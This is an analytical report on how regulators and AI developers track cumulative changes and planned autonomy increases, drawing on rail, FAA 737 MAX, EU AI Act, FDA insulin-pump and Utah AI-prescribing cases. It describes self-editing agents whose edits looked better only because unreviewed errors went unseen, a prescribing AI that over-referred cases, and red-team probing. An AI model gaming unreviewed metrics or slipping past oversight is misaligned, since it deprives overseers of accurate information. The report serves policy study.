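
In a hypothetical example, a signaler uses a camera to confirm that a level crossing, where a road crosses the tracks, is clear before each train. The railway raises the train speed limit from 100 to 120 km/h. A year later, it gives the signaler two more crossings to watch. Then it replaces the signaler's check with an automatic obstacle detector of a kind it already uses elsewhere, and the signaler looks only when the detector raises an alarm. The railway finds each of these changes insignificant. Finally, it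 doubles the number of trains, which looks like a scheduling change.

Additionality requires the company to consider the new timetable along with the other three changes. The company must then consider whether it is safe to have twice as many trains, traveling faster, at a crossing that nobody routinely watches. The combined change might well be significant, even though the last change involved no equipment.

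The test depends on the company's records of earlier changes and on how it defines the "system". If the timetable office treats its change as one to the train service and the signaling department treats the detector as one to the crossing, nobody considers the two together. Article 4 also does not define "recent". Recital 10, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, refers to all safety-related changes affecting the same part of the system since the regulation took effect, which could mean more than a decade of records. The count excludes changes that the company judged significant, because they have already been through the full assessment.

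There is little public evidence on how well additionality works. A company has to document its reasons, but a finding of "not significant" normally stays in its own files, much as a letter to file does. Companies also have an incentive to reach that finding, because a significant change requires more analysis and an outside assessor. The criterion does at least require a company to record its reasoning about earlier changes, which an inspector could later challenge.

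### An airliner on a 1967 certificate

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that develops a new model from an old one can ask the FAA to amend the existing certificate. Safety requirements will usually have become stricter since the original was approved, so the FAA has to decide which edition the new model must meet.

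The changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, requires a manufacturer by default to apply the current edition of the airworthiness standards to whatever it changes and to the areas the change affects. The manufacturer may use an older edition if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. It may also use one for areas the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the newer requirement would be impractical or add little to safety.

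When the FAA decides whether a design change is significant, it must consider the change "in context with all previous relevant design changes". This should prevent a manufacturer from turning one aircraft into another through small amendments without meeting newer requirements. A change is always significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions on which the FAA certified the earlier model.

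The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in December 1967. Boeing later lengthened the aircraft, fitted larger engines in the 1980s and gave it a new wing in the 1990s. In March 2017, the FAA amended the same certificate to cover the 737 MAX, which had even larger engines. The FAA applied recent requirements to much of the MAX but allowed exceptions, including one for the system that alerts pilots to faults. Newer requirements for that system include a way for pilots to silence a false alert that interferes with flying the aircraft. Boeing argued that full compliance would be impractical for the 737, and the FAA accepted older standards for parts of the alerting system.

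Regulators have good reasons to allow such exceptions. A design that has flown safely for decades has a record that no new design can match, and pilots make fewer mistakes in a cockpit they know. If every new engine required a new certificate, manufacturers might keep selling the older, less efficient model. But an exception also carries over old assumptions that may not hold for the changed aircraft.

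The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines farther forward and higher. In some maneuvers, this tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The first version could move it by up to 0.6 degrees at a time and acted only when the plane was at a steep angle to the oncoming air and under high g-forces. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended the software to lower speeds. MCAS could now move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. It no longer required high g-forces to act, and it relied on a single sensor to measure the angle.

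Boeing's change to MCAS resembles an increase in an AI agent's autonomy because it gave existing software about four times as much control and removed one of the conditions that restricted it. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the expansion, but that key certification engineers and the staff who decided on pilot training said they did not. The FAA had also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

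On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading on Lion Air Flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted MCAS movement and counter it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by making the stabilizer move, without simulating the failed sensor that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the shaking control column (a stall warning) or the conflicting speed and altitude readings that the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews faced. According to a House committee's final report in September 2020, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012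 and described the result as catastrophic.

An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the certification in 2019. It found that the FAA had followed the changed product rule and that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or human factors. Information about MCAS had reached different groups in fragments, so no one could easily recognize what the whole system could do. The panel recommended evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft and its crew. It also wanted criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards and needs a new certificate.

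The MAX is an imperfect example of gradual decline. MCAS was new to the 737, and its worst flaw, reliance on one sensor, would have been dangerous on a completely new aircraft too. The long line of derivatives helps explain why Boeing wanted the software and hoped to avoid extra pilot training, but it doesn't show that each generation was a little less safe than the last. The case shows more clearly that a rule requiring the FAA to consider earlier changes did not ensure that the right people knew about the latest one, or that anyone had tested what pilots would do.

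The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event and never overpowers the pilots. The FAA also required simulator training. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to work on revising the changed product rule to consider the whole aircraft. The act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerting after December 2022. Two more versions of the MAX were still awaiting certification at that deadline, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements. Even after two crashes, there was a plausible case for keeping the new versions consistent with the earlier ones.

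### Four choices in designing a tally

| Rule | Number or judgment | Changes that count | Who keeps the tally | What resets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 50.59 | Mostly judgment | The proposed change alone | Nobody has to, although the operator's records would allow it | Every change |
| Nuclear, Guide 1.174 | Numbers with blurred limits | Changes sent for approval and not yet in the risk model | The operator, which submits it to the NRC | Updating the model resets the increase but not the total |
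| Rail, additionality | Expert judgment | Recent safety-related changes judged not significant | The company making the change | A full assessment |
| Aviation, 21.101 | Judgment, with two automatic triggers | Previous relevant design changes | The manufacturer, with the FAA deciding | Meeting newer requirements |

A company that relies on judgment has to re-examine the earlier changes themselves, as the railway does at its crossing, because findings of "not significant" can't be added up like numbers. But people using judgment can consider things that a model leaves out, such as a signaler with too many crossings to watch. The eight criteria in 50.59 suggest a way to combine numbers and judgment, with a limit on the amount of risk and a separate trigger for any new kind of accident. That trigger would have suited step 6 in the invoice example, where the agent gained control of the supplier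 register.

In all these systems, the company making the changes keeps most of the records, which is hard to avoid because nobody else sees every change. Getting the whole record to one reviewer matters more than who keeps it. The NRC at least receives regular summaries, while FAA staff in different offices each had only part of the information about MCAS.

The resets differ most in what they require of a company. A railway must put the system through a full assessment and a manufacturer must meet newer requirements, so both resets involve fresh scrutiny or a real improvement. Under the nuclear rules, by contrast, the 50.59 reference moves because the operator has made a change, and the Guide 1.174 count of increases restarts because somebody has updated a model. The operator needs an accurate, current description of the plant to run it safely, but could also keep the originally approved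 version for comparison. A tally for AI agents would likewise need to keep the current record of what an agent may do separate from the approved version, so that updating the record did not also count as approval.

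## Do rules for AI systems use fixed baselines or changes approved in advance?

The EU AI Act uses both fixed baselines and changes approved in advance, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for listed purposes such as screening job applicants or judging whether a person is creditworthy. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and other matters. Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that this assessment fixes a baseline consisting of the system's intended purpose and the requirements for working properly.

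The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the ordinary rules apply to them, including the high-risk rules for agents that count as high-risk. The invoice agent probably does not, because paying suppliers is not a listed purpose. Its owner could then take all eight autonomy steps without a conformity assessment, and there would be no version approved under the Act to compare the agent with. An agent that assesses people for loans would count as high-risk.

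Even for that agent, the high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for the listed purposes and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated July 8, amended the Act and entered into force on July 27, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

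### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. The modified system then counts as new and needs its own conformity assessment. CERRE's think-tank paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) cites EU product guidance that says a company does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

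Article 43(4) adds an exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV lists the contents of that documentation, and one of its many items is a detailed description of the predetermined changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The FDA, by contrast, has a whole guidance document on what a predetermined change control plan should contain.

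Lawyers can read the exemption narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, it covers only systems that keep learning, because Article 43(4) mentions no others. The sentence about those systems in Article 43(4) would also seem unnecessary if Article 3(23) already excluded every planned change. *Update Opacity* (2026) likewise ties the treatment of predetermined changes to systems that continue to learn.

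The broad reading relies on the definition itself, which applies to all AI systems and covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan. CERRE seems to read it this way. In one of its examples, the provider of a hospital's software for estimating surgical risk recalibrates the model on newer data under a change control plan. CERRE considers this update unlikely to be a substantial modification when judged on its own, even though the provider makes it and nothing suggests that the software learns by itself.

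The broad reading fits the wording better. Under that reading, Article 43(4) still serves to confirm that a provider can plan for changes that a learning system makes without anyone approving each one. But the question is still open, so a cautious provider would document every planned change to the Annex IV standard, whether or not its system learns.

*Article 96* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, a concept that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* says is vaguely described. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (May 2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on modification as forthcoming.

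### Could a provider plan an autonomy step?

Suppose a provider sells an agent that recommends a decision on each loan application, and a loan officer decides. The provider hopes the agent will later approve loans of up to €2,000 by itself, and eventually up to €10,000, while officers continue to handle every refusal.

If the provider took these steps without planning them, they could well be substantial modifications. CERRE lists changes to human oversight among those that may alter a system's risks and affect its compliance. It also cites new functions that let a system use outside tools and operate more autonomously. The steps might also change the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines to include "the specific context and conditions of use". An instruction that an officer decides every application is arguably such a condition.

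The wording of Article 3(23) does not prevent the provider from planning the steps instead. The provider could describe both steps in the initial assessment, test the agent at both limits and show that each version meets the requirements. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) similarly does not count an agent's choice of tools from a documented catalog as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented the behavior and assessed its risks. The same reasoning seems to apply in principle to a documented approval limit.

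A provider with a plan would still have to meet the requirements. Article 14 calls for human oversight that suits the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, so the provider would have to show that officers could still oversee the agent effectively once it was approving €10,000 loans.

A planned change of purpose is riskier for the provider. Recital 128, which explains the rule, and the table in *Update Opacity* both treat a changed purpose as requiring a new assessment, and neither repeats the condition that the change be unplanned. The provider could avoid the problem by defining the purpose broadly enough from the start to include an agent that approves loans. CERRE observes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to scope the initial assessment.

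That choice matters because the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for most of the listed purposes, including credit. The FDA's reviewers can reject a plan with a generous margin or a weak test, whereas the provider of a loan agent could write both the plan and the test and then judge its own plan satisfactory. Authorities could challenge that judgment later, but the agent might have been approving loans for months by then.

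### Adding up small updates

Like the FDA's 510(k) regulation, Article 3(23) refers to "a change" and does not mention cumulative changes. The requirements provide some protection because they stay the same however many updates the provider makes. If ten updates together make a system too inaccurate to comply, it is in breach even if no single update caused the breach. Providers must also monitor whether their systems continue to comply after release. But a system that starts well above the minimum could decline a long way without breaching any requirement.

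To address this problem, CERRE suggests periodically reassessing whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. Everyday updates could continue between assessments. CERRE adds that the benefit must be weighed against the extra compliance work. Companies including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, so it is somewhat reassuring that the paper discusses such a check. However, the author alone is responsible for the paper's views, and the brief proposal doesn't specify an interval or threshold.

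Nannini and colleagues describe the records such a check would need. They recommend saving versions of an agent's tool catalog, memory and policy settings at set intervals, and monitoring its behavior against the conformity-assessment baseline. Drift beyond a defined threshold would trigger a reassessment. For the loan agent, each saved version would also have to include the agent's approval limit and the decisions that officers still make. Otherwise, the provider could show that the agent's judgment hadn't changed but miss that the agent was now acting on it without an officer.

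The provider also has to decide where the system begins and ends, much as a European railway does. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, notes that an agent and the smaller agents it delegates to may count as one system or several. In CERRE's hospital example, the surgical-risk software passes its scores to a separate system that watches for deterioration after surgery and sets looser alarm thresholds for low-risk patients. The planned recalibration makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. It also changes what a given score means, so the second system may become worse at detecting deterioration even though it is unchanged. If the plan required tests of only the updated system, the provider would miss this.

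### A simulated plan for an agent that changes itself

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes a way to apply Article 43(4) to agents that revise their own instructions. The provider would keep the language model fixed and allow changes only to the harness, which here means the instructions, the tool logic and the way the agent combines its tasks. Before release, the provider would list the permitted edits and the acceptance test in the technical documentation. Reviewers would then know in advance every version the agent could reach.

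Akhtyamov tested the idea in a simulation of financial screening. The agent receives alerts about people or companies whose names match, for example, an official list or critical news coverage, and flags or clears each case. Partway through, a regulator reinterprets the rules so that fewer cases need a flag, and the existing version of the agent starts flagging too many. A program then proposes edits. An edit takes effect only if it significantly reduces the type of error that prompted it and introduces errors in no more than 0.5% of the past cases that the current version gets right.

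Over 90 runs, the test accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of them increased errors on a separate set of past cases. Akhtyamov also tried a looser rule that accepted any edit with fewer visible errors in recent cases. It accepted 550 edits, and 309 of them increased errors. In 49 of the 90 runs, the final version missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

The looser rule failed because simulated analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they could easily see wrong flags but rarely saw cases the agent had wrongly cleared. An edit that stopped the agent from flagging cases therefore looked like an improvement. The invoice company's clean morning lists could mislead the company in the same way.

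The stricter test compares each edited version only with the one before it, so the 0.5% losses could add up over a long series of edits. No run in the simulation accepted more than four edits, but a provider could prevent the problem by also comparing each edited version with the one in the conformity assessment.

A test written in advance can also become outdated. When Akhtyamov left the past cases labeled under the old interpretation, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly correct. Before the test could accept a correct proposal, someone had to turn the regulator's new interpretation into a rule and relabel the cases. An agent's plan would therefore need a way to revise the test when the law changes, without letting the provider relax it whenever an update fails.

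The simulation is better evidence of how an acceptance test can work than of how a real agent would behave. Akhtyamov used simple programs in place of language models, and the available edits included the right answer. The audit cases were also very similar to the test cases, so finding no harmful edits among them is weak evidence. No regulator has reviewed the design. The edits changed which cases the agent flagged, but not which of its actions needed a person's approval, so the results provide little evidence about stepwise increases in autonomy.

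### Safety reports for general-purpose models

Most agents run on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, and the Act has separate rules for these models. Developers of models that could pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm, can follow a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The Commission says that a model's level of autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates models as posing systemic risk.

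Under the code, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would mean that explanation no longer holds. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The code's examples include further training, access to more tools and a material change in how other systems use the model. Before releasing such a change, the developer must finish a full risk assessment and update the report. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose abilities and tools have not changed.

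These rules come close to a fixed baseline. The developer must check whether the original explanation still holds, which is a better test than whether the latest change was large. The rules also mention tools, which is useful for agents because a new tool can let an unchanged model do much more. But the developer decides what is "material", and each updated report contains a new explanation that becomes the baseline for judging later changes.

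The code also lets a developer rely on an earlier model, which it calls a "safe reference model". For a given risk, a new model may count as "similarly safe or safer" if three conditions hold:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant risk benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error;
- no known difference in the models' design, abilities, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

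A model with this status can skip some of the usual work, including evaluation by independent outsiders, which saves effort when a developer releases a minor variant. A reference model must normally have been through the full risk process, with its report sent to the AI Office. A new model that meets these conditions also appears to qualify as a reference for the next one, so small differences could add up, as they can along a chain of predicates in the system for medical devices. The code makes such a build-up less likely by allowing only negligible differences in scores.

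Models already on the market before the code was published can serve as references without having gone through the full process, provided the developer knows enough about them and has no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. The FDA made a similar allowance for devices sold before May 1976. Starting from products already in use is practical, but the first model or device in a series of comparisons may then never have been examined to the new standard.

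These rules all concern the model and its developer. If a company stops requiring a clerk to approve an invoice agent's actions, the developer of the underlying model may never know.

### When developers test their models again

Several AI developers adopted cumulative triggers before the EU code existed. In their early safety policies, they promised to repeat their tests for dangerous abilities after a set amount of growth in "effective compute". Effective compute combines the computing power used for training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

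| Developer and date of policy | Original trigger for new tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | A more than twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress |

Anthropic made the baseline explicit in October 2024. It would compare a new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, and would run another assessment if effective compute had grown fourfold or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Suppose Anthropic assesses a model and then builds four more, each using 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. Each increase is well below fourfold, but the fourth new model uses about 5.1 times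 the effective compute of the assessed model, so it triggers another comprehensive assessment.

The time limit covers improvements that are hard to measure. Developers can make a model more useful through better instructions or tools without much additional training, and the time limit requires a test however small each improvement looks. It can also require a test when little has changed, but an unnecessary test usually does less harm than a missed one.

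Later policies rely more on judgment. In April 2025, OpenAI applied its framework to every new frontier model it planned to release, and to agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do, including significant ones used only inside the company. It also covered changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as significant new features, if earlier reports on the model's abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied as a result. In September 2025, Google DeepMind tied further assessments of a released model to meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Anthropic's February 2026 policy introduced risk reports due every three to six months.

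Moving away from the compute thresholds is defensible, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger and a developer can now improve a model greatly after its main training. But "meaningful" and "material" are harder for outsiders to check than a fourfold increase, and they give a developer more room to judge each update too small to matter.

Compute thresholds also measure the model rather than its permissions. The invoice company could take all eight autonomy steps with the same model, so effective compute would not grow. OpenAI's 2025 wording comes closer to covering such steps, because a new feature that lets a model act without confirmation could make an earlier report inapplicable. But it still does not include a cumulative measure of autonomy, such as the invoice company's count of payments that a clerk no longer releases.

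### Public rules and guidance beyond the EU

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Outsiders can therefore see the threshold, but each company chooses its own. The law also applies to the models themselves, not to the permissions that a business gives an agent.

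Banks already have to manage changes to the models they use for decisions such as lending. Akhtyamov reports that the revised US guidance on this subject, from April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about these systems. A bank could still track changes to a loan agent as it does for its other models, but the guidance does not cover this.

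Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective when AI acts autonomously, and that regulators need to become more active rather than just react. Their argument supports approving changes in advance, especially when an agent can complete many transactions before anyone reviews one. Feng and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent body run its own private tests and then certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. This certificate would create a fixed baseline for autonomy, with a reviewer other than the company.

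Singapore's government addressed agents directly in a voluntary governance framework in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit an agent's access to tools and data from the start, choose the points at which a person must approve its actions, and introduce agents gradually while monitoring them. Gradual introduction can work like a predetermined plan if the organization decides beforehand what results will justify each expansion. If it decides only after seeing how the last expansion went, it is comparing the agent only with its previous version.

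## Has a pre-agreed plan been allowed to raise a machine's autonomy?

Utah has approved a pre-agreed plan to raise the autonomy of an AI system that renews prescriptions, although in July 2026 doctors were still checking every order. The FDA has also let machines take over more of a patient's treatment, but in the clearest example, insulin pumps, it reviewed each step separately.

### Where the FDA's examples stop

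None of the planned changes in the FDA's six worked examples takes a decision away from a person. In the skin-lesion example, a primary care provider uses software that measures a lesion's color and growth to help diagnose it. The manufacturer then wants to offer patients a version that would advise them to see a dermatologist if the lesion looks malignant. The image analysis could stay the same, but a patient whose melanoma the software missed might never show it to a doctor. The FDA says this change introduces "many new, unconsidered risks" and requires a new submission.

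In the ventilator example, the software recommends settings and a health care provider programs them into the machine. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software for patients with a particular condition, on whom it previously had too little data. The manufacturer must check the new version against patient outcomes and adverse events. The recommendations should improve, but the provider still enters the settings.

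The FDA does not discuss letting the software set the ventilator on its own. That change would probably need a new submission, because the plan's tests rely on somebody seeing each recommendation before it takes effect. They would not show what happens if a sensor slips at night and the software keeps adjusting the ventilator based on false readings.

A device that already acts by itself can have a change plan. The software in the FDA's shoulder ultrasound example adjusts the scanner's settings automatically during an examination. It could already do this when the FDA authorized it, and the planned change only makes it better at finding abnormalities.

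The FDA was more open to planned increases in autonomy in its 2019 discussion paper. The paper used an international classification that distinguishes software that informs a doctor's decisions, software that drives them, and software that diagnoses or treats. One of its examples of a change related to intended use was a move from aiding a diagnosis to making a definitive one. A move from informing care to driving it seems to be the same type of change, and the FDA proposed that manufacturers could include that type in their plans. The final guidance largely ruled this out by keeping planned changes within the device's intended use.

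A doctor's involvement can determine whether software counts as a device. Under US law, some software that recommends treatments to doctors is not a device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA kept this condition when it revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. A company that removes the doctor may therefore need FDA authorization for the first time, even if it changes no code.

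### Insulin pumps, one step at a time

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose. Too little insulin causes damage over years and sometimes a dangerous crisis within a day, while too much can cause a seizure or death within hours. An insulin pump delivers a steady background dose, and the user adds larger doses for meals and high readings. Since 2013, manufacturers have shifted part of this work to software that reads a glucose sensor under the skin.

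In the table, "time in range" is the share of the day that a person's glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter.

| FDA decision | System | What the software does by itself | Route | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Medtronic MiniMed 530G | Stops insulin for up to two hours when glucose is low | New premarket approval | 247 people, three months: 37.5% less exposure to low glucose at night than with an ordinary sensor and pump |
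| September 2016 | Medtronic MiniMed 670G | Also adjusts background insulin every five minutes | New premarket approval | 124 people, three months, no comparison group: time in range rose from 66.7% to 72.2% |
| December 2019 | Tandem Control-IQ | Adjusts background insulin and gives correction doses up to once an hour | De Novo | 168 people, six months: time in range rose from 61% to 71%, and stayed at 59% in the comparison group |
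| April 2023 | Medtronic MiniMed 780G | Adjusts background insulin and gives correction doses as often as every five minutes | Supplement to the 670G's approval | 157 people, three months, no comparison group: time in range rose from 68.8% to 74.5% |

The FDA reviewed all four systems before they went on sale, and people had first used each new level of automation in a trial. Medtronic did not need a completely new approval for the 780G, but it still ran a trial of the correction doses. The first three decisions came before Congress created predetermined change control plans, so neither Medtronic nor Tandem could have used one for those systems. The sequence therefore shows how the FDA handled these steps without plans, but not that it would have rejected one.

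The pumps' mistakes also became harder to undo. If the 530G acts on a false low reading, the user goes without insulin for up to two hours, which usually causes a high reading that the user can correct. A pump that adds insulin after a false high reading can cause a severe low, and nobody can take the insulin back out. Users of the later systems still enter their meals, and the pump falls back on a preset rate if the software loses the sensor signal.

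In May 2023, the FDA cleared the iLet through the 510(k) route. The user enters only their weight to start and a rough size for each meal, and the device works out every insulin dose. In a 13-week trial of 326 people, iLet users' average glucose improved more than it did with standard care. They also had more episodes of severe low glucose, with 17.7 per 100 person-years compared with 10.8. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but a trial of this size also can't rule out a real increase in such a rare harm.

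Separate reviews take time. European patients could use the 780G almost three years before Americans, although an FDA warning about Medtronic's quality controls explains part of the delay. From about 2015, some people with diabetes built their own automated systems from existing pumps and shared software instead of waiting for a manufacturer. A slow process can push users toward versions that no regulator has examined, which is a fair argument for agreeing on some steps in advance.

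### Utah's plan for renewing prescriptions

The AI company Doctronic runs a chatbot that renews prescriptions for Utah residents. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in JAMA Health Forum, reports that the system may renew 192 drugs, for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression.

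State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an office that can temporarily suspend state rules for a company if the agency that enforces them agrees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. All the parties signed it in October 2025, though its heading still says "draft". Doctronic's service went live in January 2026.

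The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Renewals that a physician checks | When the physician checks them | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All those for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | How often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree, and whether the prescription arrives |
| 2 | All those for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards | The same, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
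| 3 | A sample of 5–10% each month | Afterwards | The same, and patients' satisfaction and the time a renewal takes |

The invoice company reduced its review in much the same way, from approving each payment to reading a morning list and then a monthly sample. But Utah and Doctronic wrote down all the stages before the first patient used the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that Doctronic needs the office's approval to move from the first phase to the second, and that a pilot cannot advance if it misses a benchmark.

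This arrangement is looser than an FDA change control plan. A manufacturer with an FDA plan may make a change as soon as it passes the agreed test, whereas Doctronic must also persuade the office. The office's decision makes up for a weakness in the signed agreement, which lists the measures but sets no pass mark for any of them. The level of agreement between the AI and physicians is supposed to be high enough, but neither the company nor the public could tell from the signed text what level that is.

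The parties also changed the condition for advancing after they signed the agreement. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, but the signed agreement set the threshold at 250 patients in total. The office later changed it to 250 prescriptions in each medication group, and each group now advances separately. It also removed the headache drug butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list.

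The new condition is much stricter. If one request in 25 were for a blood thinner, only about ten in 250 renewals would be for blood thinners. Under the new rule, physicians must see 250 renewals of blood thinners alone before the system can issue them without prior review. This is enough to find common errors but not rare ones, because even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence limit.

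### What the first months showed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, published in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the others, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

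At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals out of every 1,000 requests. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would have neither physician's support. A physician can stop those prescriptions in phase one, but in phase two they would already have gone to the pharmacy.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after the launch, describes the disagreements between physicians and the AI up to then as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical licensing board, the State of Utah adds that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two competent doctors often differ on whether to ask one more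 question, 91% agreement may be close to the best any system could achieve.

But the 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. A second physician reviewed only the renewals the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

High agreement can also hide missing information. The physicians judged each renewal on what the AI had gathered, which came largely from the patient. If a patient forgot to mention an abnormal kidney test result, the AI and both physicians could agree on the wrong answer. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot. The state's slides later listed better record requirements among the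 improvements to the pilot.

The AI was also often too cautious. Physicians considered 31% of its referrals to them unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This may be sensible, since a delayed renewal can leave someone without medicine they need. It would also be a small increase in autonomy, because fewer cases would reach a person. The phases are measured in patients and do not restart when the software changes, so Doctronic could gather its evidence with a cautious version and enter phase two with one that approves more.

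### The medical board's objection

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot because they were concerned that the AI would authorize refills without the necessary clinical oversight. They argued that the board is best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care, according to a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy. The board's head, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues learned about the program from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

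The state refused. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

The reply is convincing about phase one but much less so about the whole plan, because its main evidence of safety is the check that the plan would remove in the next phase. The board had objected to the later phases, and the state had few results on those. The state has since set up a working group with the board, and says that outside evaluators approved by the office will vet new proposals.

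Misuse was also a concern. An outside team that tried to make the system fail found possible vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that separate blocks prevented the release of controlled substances. But typical users in phase one know that a doctor will check the result. People who want a drug they should not have may try harder if they know no doctor will look first, as fraudsters might once the invoice agent controls bank details.

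In July 2026, ABC News reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The original agreement ran until October 2026, and the office had to decide whether to extend it. The plan had therefore been in use for at least six months without raising the system's autonomy. The gate may have been working, or the company may have had too few patients.

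### Utah's later pilots

Utah has since approved plans with clearer thresholds. The Utah Department of Commerce describes one for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterward.

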